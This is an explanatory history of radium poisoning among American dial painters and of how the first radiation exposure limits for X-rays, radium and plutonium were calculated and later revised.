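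Roeder insisted that the women had caught an infection outside the factory. He cited an internal report that contradicted the Harvard findings but refused to show it to Drinker. When Roeder learned that the team planned to publish, he threatened to sue, and Drinker reluctantly held the paper back. Argonne gives a milder account, in which the company requested the delay because of litigation.

US Radium had sent New Jersey's Department of Labor a version of the report with altered findings. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard colleague of the Drinkers, learned of this through the National Consumers' League, which campaigned for better working conditions. In 1925 she told Katherine Drinker that according to the state's copy "every girl is in perfect condition". The team ignored the threat and published its findings that August, 14 months after reporting to the company. When the state's labour commissioner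 received the original report, he ordered the company to carry out all the safety recommendations in it.

### Martland finds radium in living workers

The Consumers' League had been investigating the deaths since 1924. New Jersey Women's History reports that the family of one of the women asked Katherine Wiley, who led the investigation, to look into them, while Revolutions in Communication's *The radium girls and the press* attributes the request to a city health official. The League interested Hoffman in the case. In May 1925 he told the American Medical Association about five dead and twelve living patients with severe jaw infections and anaemia, and blamed the radioactive paint they had licked from their brushes. The *New York Times* reported a new radium disease on 30 May.

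Hoffman had shown that people with the same unusual illness had done the same work. He was not a doctor and had not measured anything, so a sceptic could still suspect an infection or an ingredient of the paint other than radium.

Martland supplied the missing measurements within weeks. He was the medical examiner of Essex County, which includes Orange, and could investigate suspicious deaths. Edwin Leman, a chemist at US Radium who had worked with radium for 14 years, died on 5 June 1925 of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Martland performed an autopsy and found about 14 micrograms of radioactive material in Leman's body. Von Sochocky, who had left the company in 1922, helped with the tests and suggested examining the dial painters too.

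Martland and his colleagues used an electroscope, an instrument with a strip of gold leaf that stands away from its support while it carries an electric charge. Radiation lets the charge leak away through the air, and the leaf falls. The faster it falls, the more radiation is present. Martland held the instrument 18 inches (46 cm) above the chest of Sarah Maillefer, a dial painter who was close to death, and also tested her breath. Radium inside the body turns into radon, some of which leaves in the breath. Paint on a worker's clothes might also make the leaf fall during the chest test, but radon in the breath of someone who had left the factory years earlier was good evidence of radium inside her.

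Von Sochocky tested his own breath and found it more radioactive than the workers'. He died of aplastic anaemia in November 1928.

In October 1925 Martland presented two cases he had examined after death and five living workers with radioactive breath. *Some unrecognized dangers in the use and handling of radioactive substances* (Martland, Conlon and Knef, 1925) gave a fuller account. Early X-ray workers had never had evidence like this, because X-rays leave nothing in the body to measure later, whereas radium stays in the bones after death. In October 1927 investigators exhumed Amelia Maggia, a painter who had died in September 1922, and found 48.4 micrograms of radium, nearly 500 times the 1941 limit.

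Martland was partly wrong about how radium did its damage. He thought that it collected mainly in the spleen, liver and bone marrow, and that jaws decayed because specks of paint on the gums and teeth stimulated the bacteria in the mouth. He did not think that radium in the jawbone itself contributed. After his talk, Flinn objected that he himself was finding the radium mostly in the hard, mineral part of the bone. Flinn was right, although he was working for the company. The disagreement did not matter for prevention, because the radium entered through the mouth whether it harmed the jaw from the gums or from inside the bone.

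### Flinn changes his mind

US Radium had hired Flinn in March 1925, before the Harvard report was published. In December 1926 he concluded in print that "an industrial hazard does not exist in the painting of luminous dials." He wrote that the only contrary evidence was that five employees at Orange had died of a cause nobody could determine. But Flinn's own tests with cloths had shown that a painter might swallow half a gram of paint a day, and by then Martland had been publishing measurements of radium in such workers for a year.

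Flinn then learned of a painter at the Waterbury Clock Company in Connecticut who had tripped and broken her thigh bone without falling. Her body contained about 100 µCi of radium, and she died in 1927. Flinn now thought radium was at least part of the cause. In 1928 he wrote that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble", though he considered the mechanism unclear. The Connecticut case may have persuaded him because it was harder to blame on something peculiar to the Orange plant.

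It is difficult to say how much US Radium's money influenced him. He published his change of mind, which a hired advocate might have avoided. But his first conclusion gave the company a respectable scientific opinion to cite while it faced its first lawsuits.

### The bone cancers

In September 1927 Martland examined the body of a former dial painter, aged 35, who had been healthy when she left the work about eight years earlier. She had aplastic anaemia and a bone cancer in her shoulder blade. When he reviewed the 15 deaths he attributed to radium, he found a second probable bone cancer, in the thigh of a 20-year-old who had died in April 1924. Doctors had diagnosed it from her symptoms and X-ray images, without an autopsy.

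In 1929 Martland argued that two such cancers in 15 deaths were too many to be a coincidence. By 1931 he had counted five in 18 deaths among workers from the Orange plant. He also knew of a sixth death from the cancer, that of a painter who had worked in New York and Connecticut, and of two living patients. Because the cancer was so rare, these cases were strong evidence that radium caused it. But Martland counted only deaths that he already blamed on radium, so his figures were poor evidence of how likely a painter was to develop the cancer.

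He also noticed that the illness had changed. The first patients had decaying jaws and anaemia, usually within five to ten years of starting work. Later patients were often healthy for years before their bones broke without any obvious cause, and some developed cancer. So a woman who stopped licking her brush in 1925 might already have enough radium in her body to kill her.

### What the law and the newspapers changed

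US Radium settled the first two suits over deaths in 1926, without admitting liability, for about as much as workers' compensation would have paid if it had covered radium. The Consumers' League campaigned to have it covered, and New Jersey added radium necrosis to its list of compensable diseases that year. The law did not apply to earlier cases, and it required the disability to begin within five months of the last exposure. This time limit excluded nearly everyone whose illness followed the pattern Martland described. Grace Fryer, for example, left the plant in 1920 and consulted Blum about her jaw in 1924.

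In May 1927 Fryer and four other former painters sued for a total of $1.25 million. Two of them were sisters of Amelia Maggia. New Jersey allowed only two years to bring such a claim, so their lawyer, Raymond Berry, took the case to the Court of Chancery, which could waive the time limit on grounds of fairness.

Berry's scientific witness was Elizabeth Hughes, who had measured radium at the Bureau of Standards and later at US Radium. She had asked each woman to breathe through drying bottles into an electroscope, and the leaf fell at least twice as fast as usual. The company's lawyer pointed out that she was a housewife with small children, suggested that damp breath could have affected the instrument, and pressed her for an exact amount of radium. Hughes replied that she had dried the breath and tested unexposed people for comparison. She could show that radioactivity was present but not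 measure how much.

The company's experts, including Flinn, examined the five women on 22 April 1928 and detected no radium. They placed their electroscope two to three feet from the patient, whereas Martland had used 18 inches. At three feet the radiation would have been about a quarter as strong, which may explain the result. Hughes then had each woman breathe over a screen of pure zinc sulphide in a dark room, and all five produced flashes of light. That November the company had Gioacchino Failla, a leading medical physicist, test the women again, and he found that all five were radioactive.

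By then the case was over. When the court had adjourned it until September, newspapers had accused the company of waiting for the women to die. The coverage reached New Zealand, where in May 1928 the United Press Association's *Slowly Dying* described the women's decaying bones and the two-year time limit. On 4 June a federal judge, William Clark, arranged a settlement that gave each woman $10,000, a pension of $600 a year while she remained ill, and her medical and legal costs. Berry later pointed out that Clark had financial interests in the company. A year after the settlement, TIME reported that all five women were still alive and that another former employee was suing for $200,000. The first of the five died in December 1929 and the last in 1946.

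Because the parties settled, the case left no ruling that other painters could rely on. In a further settlement in 1930, Berry agreed never again to represent dial painters against the company. In *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (1935), a federal court decided that only fraudulent concealment could extend the time limit for suing, even for a painter who had not known the danger. A painter who developed cancer ten years after leaving the factory had lost the right to sue long before she knew she was ill.

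The lawsuits achieved more through the publicity they attracted. In December 1928, under pressure from Hamilton and the public, the Public Health Service held a conference on radium, which led to a medical survey of the industry. The trade also shrank. According to Argonne, US Radium closed the Orange plant in 1926 because bad publicity made it hard to find workers, whereas Harvard attributes the closure to the labour commissioner's order. Both may have contributed, but Keane and colleagues found that painting at the plant had been declining since 1920, as clock and watch makers bought the paint and applied it themselves.

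### The company's account

On 18 June 1928, two weeks after the settlement, US Radium's president defended the company in a letter to New York City's health commissioner. He wrote that the company had, out of kindness, hired people who were "physically unfit to procure employment in other lines of industry", and that the public now blamed radium for whatever was wrong with them. This does not explain the radium in the bodies of dead workers, though it might account for a few doubtful claims.

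Health officials inspected the plants for phosphorus after the case of October 1922, and by January 1923 Szamatolski had blamed radium in a letter. Yet the president said the company first heard of trouble in early 1924, when a dental firm reported suspected phosphorus poisoning. The company may never have seen the letter, but it could hardly have missed the inspections.

The president also wrote that the company had sterilised its brushes and given "absolute instructions" not to point them with the lips, because it suspected the brushes themselves. If the instructions came in early 1924, the company adopted a good rule for the wrong reason, before any evidence against radium had been published. But the Harvard team still advised painters against the practice after visiting that April, so either the order came later than the letter implies or the painters were not following it. The Radium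 Dial Company, which ran a large plant in Ottawa, Illinois, told Kjaer in 1925 that it was practically impossible to keep its workers from using their mouths.

The most damaging part of the letter is the president's admission that Drinker had reported in June 1924 that radium looked suspicious. He did not mention the altered copy, the threat to sue or Martland. He praised Flinn's finding that there was no hazard, though he conceded that Flinn had since blamed radioactivity for one woman's condition. Sharpe concludes that the company, the workers and the doctors did not know how dangerous radium was. That is a fair defence of what the company did in 1917, but a much weaker defence of what it did after June 1924, because by then its own consultants had named the likely cause and told it what to stop.

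### The end of lip-pointing

In 1929 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a national survey and a medical review in *Radium poisoning* (Martland and Stewart, 1929). Investigators had visited 31 plants, including every important one, and found 42 cases of radiation poisoning, 23 of them fatal. Thirty-three of the 42 were dial painters, all of whom had pointed their brushes with their lips, and 25 of these painters came from Orange. The investigators estimated that fewer than 2,000 people had ever painted dials in the United States. Ethelbert Stewart, the commissioner of labor statistics, suggested banning radium dials altogether because the public did not need them.

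No ban followed, but lip-pointing had mostly stopped by then. Argonne places the change around 1925, and Evans dated it to 1926. The date probably varied from plant to plant. Both dates fall before the five women's lawsuit and about 15 years before the first numerical limit on radium in the body. By 1925, Hoffman, the Harvard team and Martland had all publicly connected the illness with the paint. The rule against lip-pointing was also easy to follow, since a painter could use a cloth instead.

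The earlier delay was about two and a half years, if measured from Szamatolski's letter to the publications of 1925. The company had the Harvard team's advice for more than a year of that time.

Argonne traced more than 4,000 people who had worked in the industry and knew of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who started after 1925. Other measures deserve some of the credit, because many of the later workers started during the Second World War, when the 1941 limit also protected them. People hired between 1926 and 1940 would be the best test of the rule by itself, but there were far fewer of them because hiring had dropped sharply.

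The rule against licking brushes did not keep all the radium out of workers' bodies. Between June 1929 and March 1930, Public Health Service investigators examined hundreds of workers and compared those who had started before 1927 with those who had started later. The highest body burden was 11.3 µCi among the earlier workers and 3.5 µCi among the newer ones, which was still 35 times the limit set in 1941. Some of the newer workers may have continued to lick their brushes, but the factory dust also contained radium. The investigators made 28 recommendations for reducing the hazard, but their full report did not appear until 1933.

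The rule also could not protect anyone from radiation outside the body. Kjaer suspected that gamma rays, which are similar to X-rays, had contributed to the anaemia at Orange, because the dial painters there shared a building with a laboratory that refined large amounts of radioactive material. Nobody seems to have followed this up at the time. In 1969 investigators exhumed one of the workers on Martland's list, who had died of anaemia in 1922, and found too little radium in the body for swallowed radium to be a likely cause of death. No surviving records allow an estimate of the radiation in the painting rooms at Orange.

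A later survey of several other plants, made after lip-pointing had ended, found external doses equivalent to roughly 7 to 460 millisieverts a year. The highest was about 23 times the present international limit. Stewart had recognised in 1929 that new methods of applying the paint could eliminate the brush, but that each worker would then handle twice as much radium.

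## How the first exposure limits were calculated from incomplete evidence

X-ray operators could keep their distance from the tube, and dial painters could keep the brush out of their mouths, without anyone knowing how much radiation was dangerous. But an engineer deciding how thick to make a lead wall needed a figure for how much radiation could safely come through, because lead never stops X-rays completely.

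Experts based the first exposure limits on the tolerance dose, a radiotherapy term for the most radiation that tissue could receive without visible damage. Hermann Wintz, a professor at Erlangen in Germany, criticized this standard in the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931), which he wrote with the help of the physicist Walther Rump. He noted that tissue that had received a tolerance dose looked normal but was less able to withstand other stresses, and that even half the dose could weaken it. A harmless dose would have to leave the cells entirely unaffected, and he thought it impossible to determine one exactly.

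Wintz settled for a dose after which doctors could find no change in the body, so the limit depended on what they could detect. They could see reddened skin and count blood cells, but had no way to detect a cancer that would appear fifteen years later.

### A hundredth of an erythema dose

In September 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed the first widely used tolerance dose at a meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, and he published it the next year. He had studied several well-run X-ray departments where the staff appeared healthy, and calculated the staff's exposure from the voltage and current of the tubes, the filters, the distances and the working hours. According to the League of Nations, he found that they absorbed about a hundredth of an erythema dose a month, and he took that as a safe level.

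The later limit in roentgens follows in a few steps:

1. A month had about 200 working hours, so an operator would need 20,000 hours, or about eight years, to receive one full erythema dose.
2. A survey of X-ray clinics put the average erythema dose at roughly 600 R.
3. A hundredth of 600 R is 6 R a month.
4. Spread over 30 days, 6 R a month is 0.2 R a day. Spread over 25 working days, it is 0.24 R.

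The arithmetic was simple, but there was little evidence behind it. Wintz mentioned several installations but did not say how many people were involved. Together, the departments probably had a few dozen staff at most. Nobody could have observed them for long under these conditions, either. Wintz wrote that reliable measurements had become possible only quite recently, in departments with modern equipment and fully enclosed tubes. Because cancer can take years to appear after exposure, good health in 1924 was also weak evidence that the staff would not develop it later.

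It is also unclear whether Mutscheller included a safety margin. In some later accounts, he estimated that staff received a tenth of an erythema dose a month and divided by ten to be safe. In Wintz's version, staff received a hundredth, so the limit matched what good departments were already achieving and included no deliberate margin. Wintz's version is somewhat more credible because he wrote only six years after the paper and cited it directly.

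Wintz thought it would be interesting to study injured operators and find out how much radiation had hurt them, but that this had become impossible. Badly shielded tubes had made some parts of a room much more dangerous than others, and nobody had recorded where each person stood. He also suspected that developing chemicals, disinfectants and bad air had contributed to the injuries. So Mutscheller studied healthy people instead. Studying them could show that a certain exposure did no obvious harm over a few years, but not how much more would injure them.

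In Sweden, Rolf Sievert proposed a similar limit in 1925, a tenth of an erythema dose a year. Mutscheller's monthly figure adds up to 0.12 of an erythema dose a year. Sievert used much the same approach as Mutscheller, so their agreement supports the limit less than agreement between independent methods would.

### How far the estimates disagreed

Other experts came to very different conclusions. The figures below come from the League's report, converted to roentgens per eight-hour working day:

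| Basis of the figure | R per working day |
|---|---|
| A proposal of 1 R a month, to allow for the effect of X-rays on the air in the room | 0.04 |
| Highest yearly exposure found in measurements at clinics in Cleveland and New York | 0.08 |
| Mutscheller's hundredth of an erythema dose a month | 0.24 |
| An estimate of 0.05 to 0.1 R an hour | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Wintz's own opinion of what was safe | 2.9 |
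| One reported case in which a person tolerated the exposure for six years | 4.2 |

The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, because all of these exposures were too low to produce quick, visible injury.

Wintz thought Mutscheller's limit was probably far too strict, partly because the body seemed to cope better with radiation that arrived slowly. When doctors spread an erythema dose over five days instead of giving it in half an hour, its effect on the skin was about 35 per cent weaker. His group also exposed the same patch of skin on mice to between 6 and 60 R for an hour every day, and saw no reaction even after a considerable time. He still used a limit close to Mutscheller's in his calculations, because he didn't want to set the standard of protection too low and his own treatment rooms already met that limit.

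Wintz recognised that the skin was a poor guide to radiation's other dangers. Some operators in earlier years had received perhaps a hundred times the proposed limit and had normal-looking skin but changes in their blood. Skin damage, and in some cases cancer, came only after years of still higher doses. The erythema dose, based on skin reddening, gave physicists a rough unit, but workers behind lead screens had more reason to fear other injuries.

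The Cleveland and New York investigators found no blood changes in any of the staff, including a radiologist who worked without a lead apron and absorbed about 5 R an hour, a figure Wintz followed with an exclamation mark. The radiologist may have been remarkably resistant, but a normal blood count may equally have been weak evidence of safety.

### Why the roentgen had to come first

Ten years passed between Mutscheller's proposal and the first official limits, partly because a hundredth of an erythema dose was hard to use as a limit. Doctors could recognise a full erythema dose by waiting for the skin to redden, but a hundredth of one had no visible effect. Definitions of the full dose also varied. One was a dose that faintly reddened or bronzed the skin of 80 per cent of patients within ten to twenty days, while another was based on pronounced reddening in a young blonde.

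The roentgen solved much of this problem. It is measured with an ionisation chamber, which detects the charge that X-rays produce in air. The reading does not depend on anyone's complexion, and a chamber can record a small fraction of a roentgen as well as 600. After the Stockholm congress adopted the unit in 1928, an inspector could take a reading where the operator stood and check whether a department was within a limit.

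The new unit made measurement more reliable but did not improve the evidence about harm, so a limit of 0.2 R looked much more precise than the observations behind it. The 600 R figure was still an average of what different clinics called an erythema dose, and the choice of one hundredth was based on Mutscheller's observations of healthy operators.

### Two limits in 1934

The American limit of 0.1 R a day appears in the Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams*, dated 17 March 1934. The international protection committee adopted 0.2 R a day in Zürich that July, so the Americans can't have arrived at their figure by halving the international one. *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* gives a different account, in which the Americans reduced the international limit to 0.1 R in 1936.

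The confusion is understandable because the American committee introduced the number in a note to a handling rule. The rule limited regular radium workers to an hour a day within a metre of a patient undergoing radium treatment. In the note, the committee gave 0.1 R a day as the safe whole-body exposure to hard X-rays, as a guide for radium work, and 5 R a day as the tolerance for the fingers. It also warned that "too great reliance is not to be put on the above figures."

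The same note lists exposures that the committee considered dangerous in a single day. Holding a thinly covered 100 mg radium preparation in the bare hand was dangerous after five seconds. With forceps that kept the fingertips 10 cm away, the time rose to two hours. A nurse or technician could use these figures without measuring the radiation, so they were probably more useful in most hospitals than the limit.

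Two years later, the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1936) included 0.1 R a day in the main rules and called it the tolerance dose. The American committee therefore appears to have first published the figure in March 1934 and made it part of its X-ray rules in July 1936. Even then, the committee described the limit as provisional and advised generous safety factors.

The Americans and the international committee also measured exposure differently. The international figure applied at the surface of the body, where rays scattered back from the flesh add to the reading. The Americans measured in air with no body present, so they would record less from the same beam. This explains some of the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 R, and rounding may explain the rest. There is no sign that the Americans had better evidence of harm.

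The international limit allowed 60 R over 300 working days, or very roughly 600 millisieverts, 30 times the present international limit. The American limit allowed about half as much. Both were probably low enough to prevent skin burns, but neither committee had the evidence to judge the risk of cancer.

### What a number added to the old rules

Despite their weak basis, the limits let physicists check whether the existing shielding rules were good enough. Radiation becomes weaker with distance and as it passes through lead. Wintz combined the two effects in one formula:

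D = D₀ × e^(−μd) ÷ a²

Here D is the exposure rate where the worker stands, D₀ is the unshielded rate 1 cm from the source, a is the worker's distance from the source in centimetres, d is the thickness of the lead, and μ describes how strongly lead absorbs rays of a given energy. Once D has an upper limit, the formula gives the thickness of lead a worker needs at any distance.

The calculation showed a gap in the international rules, which based the thickness of lead only on the tube's voltage. At the same voltage, a tube that carries ten times the current produces ten times as much radiation. At 100,000 volts, where μ is 33.5 per centimetre, offsetting this increase takes another 0.7 mm of lead, but the old rules required 1.5 mm whatever the current.

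Two German researchers, Glocker and Reuss, measured the radiation 30 cm from an X-ray tube running at 80,000 volts. Behind 1 mm of lead, it was forty times the permissible rate. The excess was so large partly because the limit assumed an operator would be exposed all day, whereas a diagnostic X-ray lasted only moments. German regulations therefore allowed about ten times more radiation in diagnostic work than in deep therapy. Still, the measurement gave hospitals a reason to check shielding they might have assumed was adequate.

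A limit was most useful with new equipment, because the committee could write a rule for it without waiting for people to get hurt. By 1936 some hospitals had X-ray machines running at more than 225,000 volts, and the National Bureau of Standards acknowledged that it lacked precise data on how much lead shielding these machines needed. In its handbook, the Bureau told hospitals to test each new installation before routine use, and to correct the shielding if an operator could receive more than 0.1 R a day in any possible position.

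### How Evans measured radium in living people

Dial painters who had swallowed radium needed a limit on the amount inside their bodies rather than a limit in roentgens. Applying such a limit required a way to measure the radium in a living person. In the 1928 lawsuit, expert witnesses had struggled even to agree on whether the five women were radioactive.

Robley Evans began working on this problem in California around 1933 and continued at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the next year. Part of the radon from a patient's radium leaves in the breath, and the rest breaks down inside the body into substances that give off gamma rays. Evans measured both parts and added them.

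The breath was the simpler part, because he could collect it and measure the radon directly. Gamma rays were more difficult, since a person's flesh absorbs some of them and nobody could see how deep the radium lay. Evans had the patient bend into an arc around a Geiger counter so that the whole body was about a metre away. According to Argonne National Laboratory, he then took four readings:

- With the patient facing the counter.
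- With the patient facing away from it.
- With a known radium source placed behind the patient.
- With the same source in the same place and no patient.

Evans used the last reading to determine how strongly the counter responded to a known amount of radium. He compared it with the third to find how much radiation the body absorbed, and used the difference between the first two to estimate how deep the patient's radium was. He could then calculate how much radium the patient carried, rather than only detect it.

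Evans's later work indicates how accurate such measurements could be. In *Radium and Mesothorium Poisoning and Dosimetry and Instrumentation Techniques in Applied Radioactivity*, Evans (1960) compared measurements that MIT and Argonne had made of the same people. For the seven people with both breath and gamma-ray results from each laboratory, the totals differed by 2 to 25 per cent. These laboratories had better detectors than Evans had in 1940, so his early errors were probably larger. But even a 50 per cent error would have mattered little to a committee trying to distinguish 0.5 µCi from 5 µCi.

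The method also made a limit easy to enforce, because employers could collect breath samples at the workplace. Later, people who could not travel to MIT posted samples in one-litre flasks. Evans estimated that a person had about 0.1 microcuries of radium in the body if each litre of their breath contained one millionth of a microcurie of radon above the level in the room. To make this estimate, he had to assume that the person breathed at a typical rate and that 55 per cent of the radon escaped from the body.

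### Twenty-seven people and a limit of 0.1 µCi

Preparations for war made a limit urgent. Aircraft, ships and gun sights needed luminous dials, and the industry was about to hire many more painters. Argonne later identified 2,225 dial workers whose radium levels nobody had measured. Of these, 35 had started between 1935 and 1939, and 804 between 1940 and 1944. To get the dials without another outbreak of radium poisoning, the government needed a limit before the new workers had been exposed for long.

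An advisory committee to the Bureau of Standards took on the task. It included Evans and Martland, as well as Flinn and Failla, who had both examined dial painters for US Radium. By 1940 there were reliable measurements of 27 people:

| Radium still in the body | People | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µCi or less | 7 | None |
| 1.2 to 23 µCi | 20 | All had symptoms |

The committee chose a limit of 0.1 µCi of radium in the body and published it in 1941. This was a fifth of the highest amount found in anyone without symptoms, and a twelfth of the lowest amount found in anyone who was ill. The committee did not use a formula to choose the number. By one account, the members agreed they would be comfortable with that much radium in their own children.

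Better measurements had helped. Before Evans's method, researchers with fewer cases had suggested that 10 µCi or 1 µCi might be safe. But at least some of the 20 people with symptoms carried less than 10 µCi, and 1 µCi was only just below the smallest burden in that group.

The actual margin was much larger than the table shows. These people had swallowed radium years before Evans measured them, in many cases about two decades before, and their bodies had since got rid of most of it. He measured only the burden that remained. Yet the committee applied its limit to the amount in a worker's body at any time, including the day after she swallowed it. Argonne estimated that this made the limit stricter by a further factor of between ten and a hundred. Combined with the factor of twelve, that puts the limit between 120 and 1,200 times below the original burden of the least contaminated person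 with symptoms.

Mesothorium probably added to the margin. Half of it decays in less than six years, so only about a tenth remains after twenty. It had supplied most of the radioactivity in much of the paint at Orange, but the Geiger counters of 1940 could not distinguish its radiation from that of ordinary radium. Researchers would therefore have attributed any harm it had done to the smaller amount of radium still present, making radium seem more dangerous than it was. How much this affected the limit depends on how many of the 27 had used that paint.

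Later evidence suggests the margins were ample. In Argonne's much larger group, the risk of bone cancer in women appeared to be very low when less than 100 µCi of ordinary radium had entered the blood. A worker who never had more than 0.1 µCi in her body would normally have absorbed far less than that. But the committee could not have known this in 1941 from its 27 cases.

### What seven healthy people can show

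The seven people without symptoms are limited evidence that their burdens were safe. If they were a random sample of everyone with a similar burden, and each had the same probability p of becoming ill, the probability that all seven would be healthy is (1 − p)⁷.

If p were 10 per cent, all seven would be healthy about 48 per cent of the time, so the result would be unsurprising. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the evidence, statisticians often look for the value of p at which seven healthy people would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

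(1 − p)⁷ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

With all seven people healthy, a risk of up to about 35 per cent therefore remains possible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a third of people with such burdens became ill, a sample of seven could still include none of them. The 35 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate of the likely risk. This is a modern check and was not part of the committee's reasoning.

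Larger samples narrow the range of possible risks slowly. For comparison with Mutscheller's operators, a sample of thirty people, all healthy, would leave a risk of about 10 per cent possible. To rule out a risk above 1 per cent, the committee would have needed 299 people, all healthy.

The seven were not a random sample either. Evans's full method worked only on living patients, so the sample left out anyone who had already died. People with symptoms also had more reason to get measured. These biases would have affected the results in different ways, and nobody could say by how much. Some of the seven might also have become ill after 1941, because bone cancer can take many years to appear.

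The 27 cases were much better evidence that the amount of radium mattered than that 0.1 µCi was safe. Everyone with symptoms had more radium in their body than everyone without symptoms. If the amount had nothing to do with illness, the chance that the seven people without symptoms would be the seven with the least radium would be about one in 888,000. The committee therefore had good reason to believe that less radium was safer, but it had little direct evidence of how safe 0.1 µCi was and relied on wide margins to make up for that.

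### Why rats could not replace people

Researchers can give rats exact doses of radium and watch them for their whole lives, but rats proved much less sensitive to it than people in experiments that Evans and his colleagues ran during the war and published in 1944. For the same body weight, a rat needed about 150 times as much radium as a person to develop certain chronic symptoms. Relative to the amount of calcium in the skeleton, it needed about 250 times as much.

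A committee that had only the rat data, scaled the dose by body weight and used the same safety margins might have set the limit at 15 µCi instead of 0.1 µCi. That limit would have been more than twelve times the lowest burden among the 20 people with symptoms. Evans concluded that even a few measurements of people were far more important for setting a human limit than the most elaborate animal experiments.

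But some hazards had no human record. The most pressing was plutonium, which the wartime atomic bomb project was beginning to produce in large quantities. Much like radium, it gives off alpha particles and settles in bone, but nobody had lived with plutonium in their body for twenty years. The project could not reasonably wait to see how it affected workers.

### Carrying the radium limit over to plutonium

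The solution was to use radium as a reference. Researchers gave radium to one group of animals and plutonium to another, and compared how much of each caused the same injury. They then applied that ratio to people:

Human limit for plutonium = human limit for radium × (harmful dose of plutonium in animals ÷ harmful dose of radium in animals)

Suppose, for example, that 10 µCi of radium and 6 µCi of plutonium did the same damage in an animal. The ratio would be 0.6, so the human limit for plutonium would be 0.6 times the radium limit of 0.1 µCi, or 0.06 µCi. Even if the animal could withstand 150 times as much as a person, the 150 would cancel out as long as it applied to both substances.

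Evans later described the method in general terms and called the radium limit a "pivot point" for bone-seeking substances. He also stated its main assumption, that the ratio is reasonably similar in different species. The method fails if an animal gets rid of plutonium much faster than a person does but handles radium in the same way. Researchers could check whether the ratios agreed in several species, but agreement would only make the assumption about people more plausible. Any error in the radium limit would also carry over to every limit derived from it.

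Project scientists proposed the first plutonium limit in 1944, using physics rather than animal experiments. They calculated that 5 micrograms of plutonium, which has an activity of 0.3 µCi, would deposit energy in the body at the same rate as the permitted 0.1 µCi of radium. The permitted activity was higher for plutonium because each radium atom decays into a series of other radioactive atoms, several of which also emit alpha particles, while plutonium's immediate product decays so slowly that it adds almost no energy.

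By 1945 animal comparisons had shown that plutonium was more damaging than the calculation implied. The same amount of energy did more harm when it came from plutonium than from radium, partly because the two metals settle differently in the body. The project cut the limit to a fifth of its original value, about 0.06 µCi. Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors produced the plutonium, used 0.03 µCi, a tenth of the original limit. These reductions came within about a year, although no worker was known to have been harmed by plutonium.

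### Protection in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had exposure limits before most of its workers were exposed. Early X-ray users and dial painters had started work without any. *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* records that the project applied the American limit of 0.1 R a day to its staff and used the 1941 limit as a starting point for limiting substances inside the body.

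It also employed people to make sure workers stayed within the limits. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the first reactors, set up a Health Division in the summer of 1942, before the first reactor ran that December. By July 1945, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the division had sections for clinical medicine, biological research and industrial hazards. Physicians examined the staff, and physicists measured radiation in the workplace, a speciality that became known as health physics.

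Workers carried small ionisation chambers and badges containing photographic film. The 1936 X-ray handbook had already recommended both for checking the places where operators stood, and the project made such measurements routine. A supervisor could learn within days that someone had received too much radiation, without waiting for the person's skin or blood to change.

The project had strong reasons to go to this expense. It was about to create far more radioactive material than anyone had ever handled, and its leaders knew what had happened to the dial painters. It also had money, military authority and a workforce it could not easily replace. A hospital with one X-ray machine had none of these, so it would be unfair to judge every earlier employer by the project's speed.

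Its biologists applied the limits and also tested them. According to *Maximum Permissible Dose*, they probably carried out more radiation experiments in two or three years than other researchers had in the previous two or three decades. The results essentially upheld the limits of 1936 and 1941. This was stronger evidence than Mutscheller's healthy operators had provided, because the biologists could vary the dose and compare exposed animals with unexposed ones. But two or three years was too short to find out how many workers would develop cancer later in life, and the animal experiments could not show this either.

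## How the limits changed as the understanding of harm changed

The committees that set the limits of 1934 and 1941 expected to revise them. By 1990 the international limit for people who worked with radiation had fallen to about one twenty-fifth of the 1934 figure:

| Year | Approximate mSv a year | Evidence | Pressure for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | No limit; staff received about 1,000 | Burns, blood damage and deaths among X-ray workers | Newspaper coverage of radiologists' deaths |
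| 1934 | 500 | Apparently healthy staff in well-run X-ray departments | Engineers needed a figure for designing shielding |
| 1950 | 150 | Leukaemia in radiologists; mutations in fruit flies | The atomic industry was about to employ many more people |
| 1958 | 50 on average | Leukaemia in atomic bomb survivors; estimates of inherited harm | Public concern about fallout from nuclear tests |
| 1990 | 20 on average | More cancers among the survivors as they aged; better estimates of their doses | British advisers had already recommended a lower figure in 1987 |

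The 1934 figure assumes 250 working days a year. With 300 days it would be 600.

### From injuries to probabilities

The international committee wanted its 1934 limit to prevent burns and damage to the blood. It believed these do not occur below a certain dose, so it only had to set the limit below that dose. But if every dose adds to the probability of cancer or inherited mutations, only a limit of zero would prevent every case, and a committee that sets a higher limit has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

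The first evidence for a risk of this kind came from fruit flies. In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller exposed flies to X-rays and counted the mutations they passed on. Klos and Rentetzi (2026), in *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis*, stress that he could measure how often mutations occurred and relate this to the dose. When Muller accepted the Nobel Prize in 1946, he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose." He was extrapolating, because even the lowest doses in fly experiments of that period were hundreds of times what an American worker was allowed to receive in a day.

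Evidence linking radiation to cancer came from the deaths of radiologists. In 1944 the American doctor Herman March reviewed physicians' obituaries and found leukaemia about ten times as often among radiologists as among other doctors. Differences in wealth or medical care could hardly explain this, since both groups were doctors. But nobody had measured how much radiation the radiologists had received over their careers, so the comparison was little help in setting a dose limit.

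In 1950 the ICRP met for the first time since 1937. Its members thought the old limit was very close to the dose at which injuries might begin, and they cut it to about 150 mSv a year. The growth of atomic energy was another reason for caution, because a risk that caused a handful of cases among a few thousand radiologists could cause far more in a much larger workforce.

By the early 1950s doctors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were finding more leukaemia among survivors who had been close to the explosions than among those farther away. The survivors provided much better evidence than the radiologists because there were tens of thousands of them, of all ages, and researchers could estimate each person's dose from their location and shielding. But the survivors had received their doses in an instant, while a worker's dose builds up over decades, which gives cells time to repair themselves.

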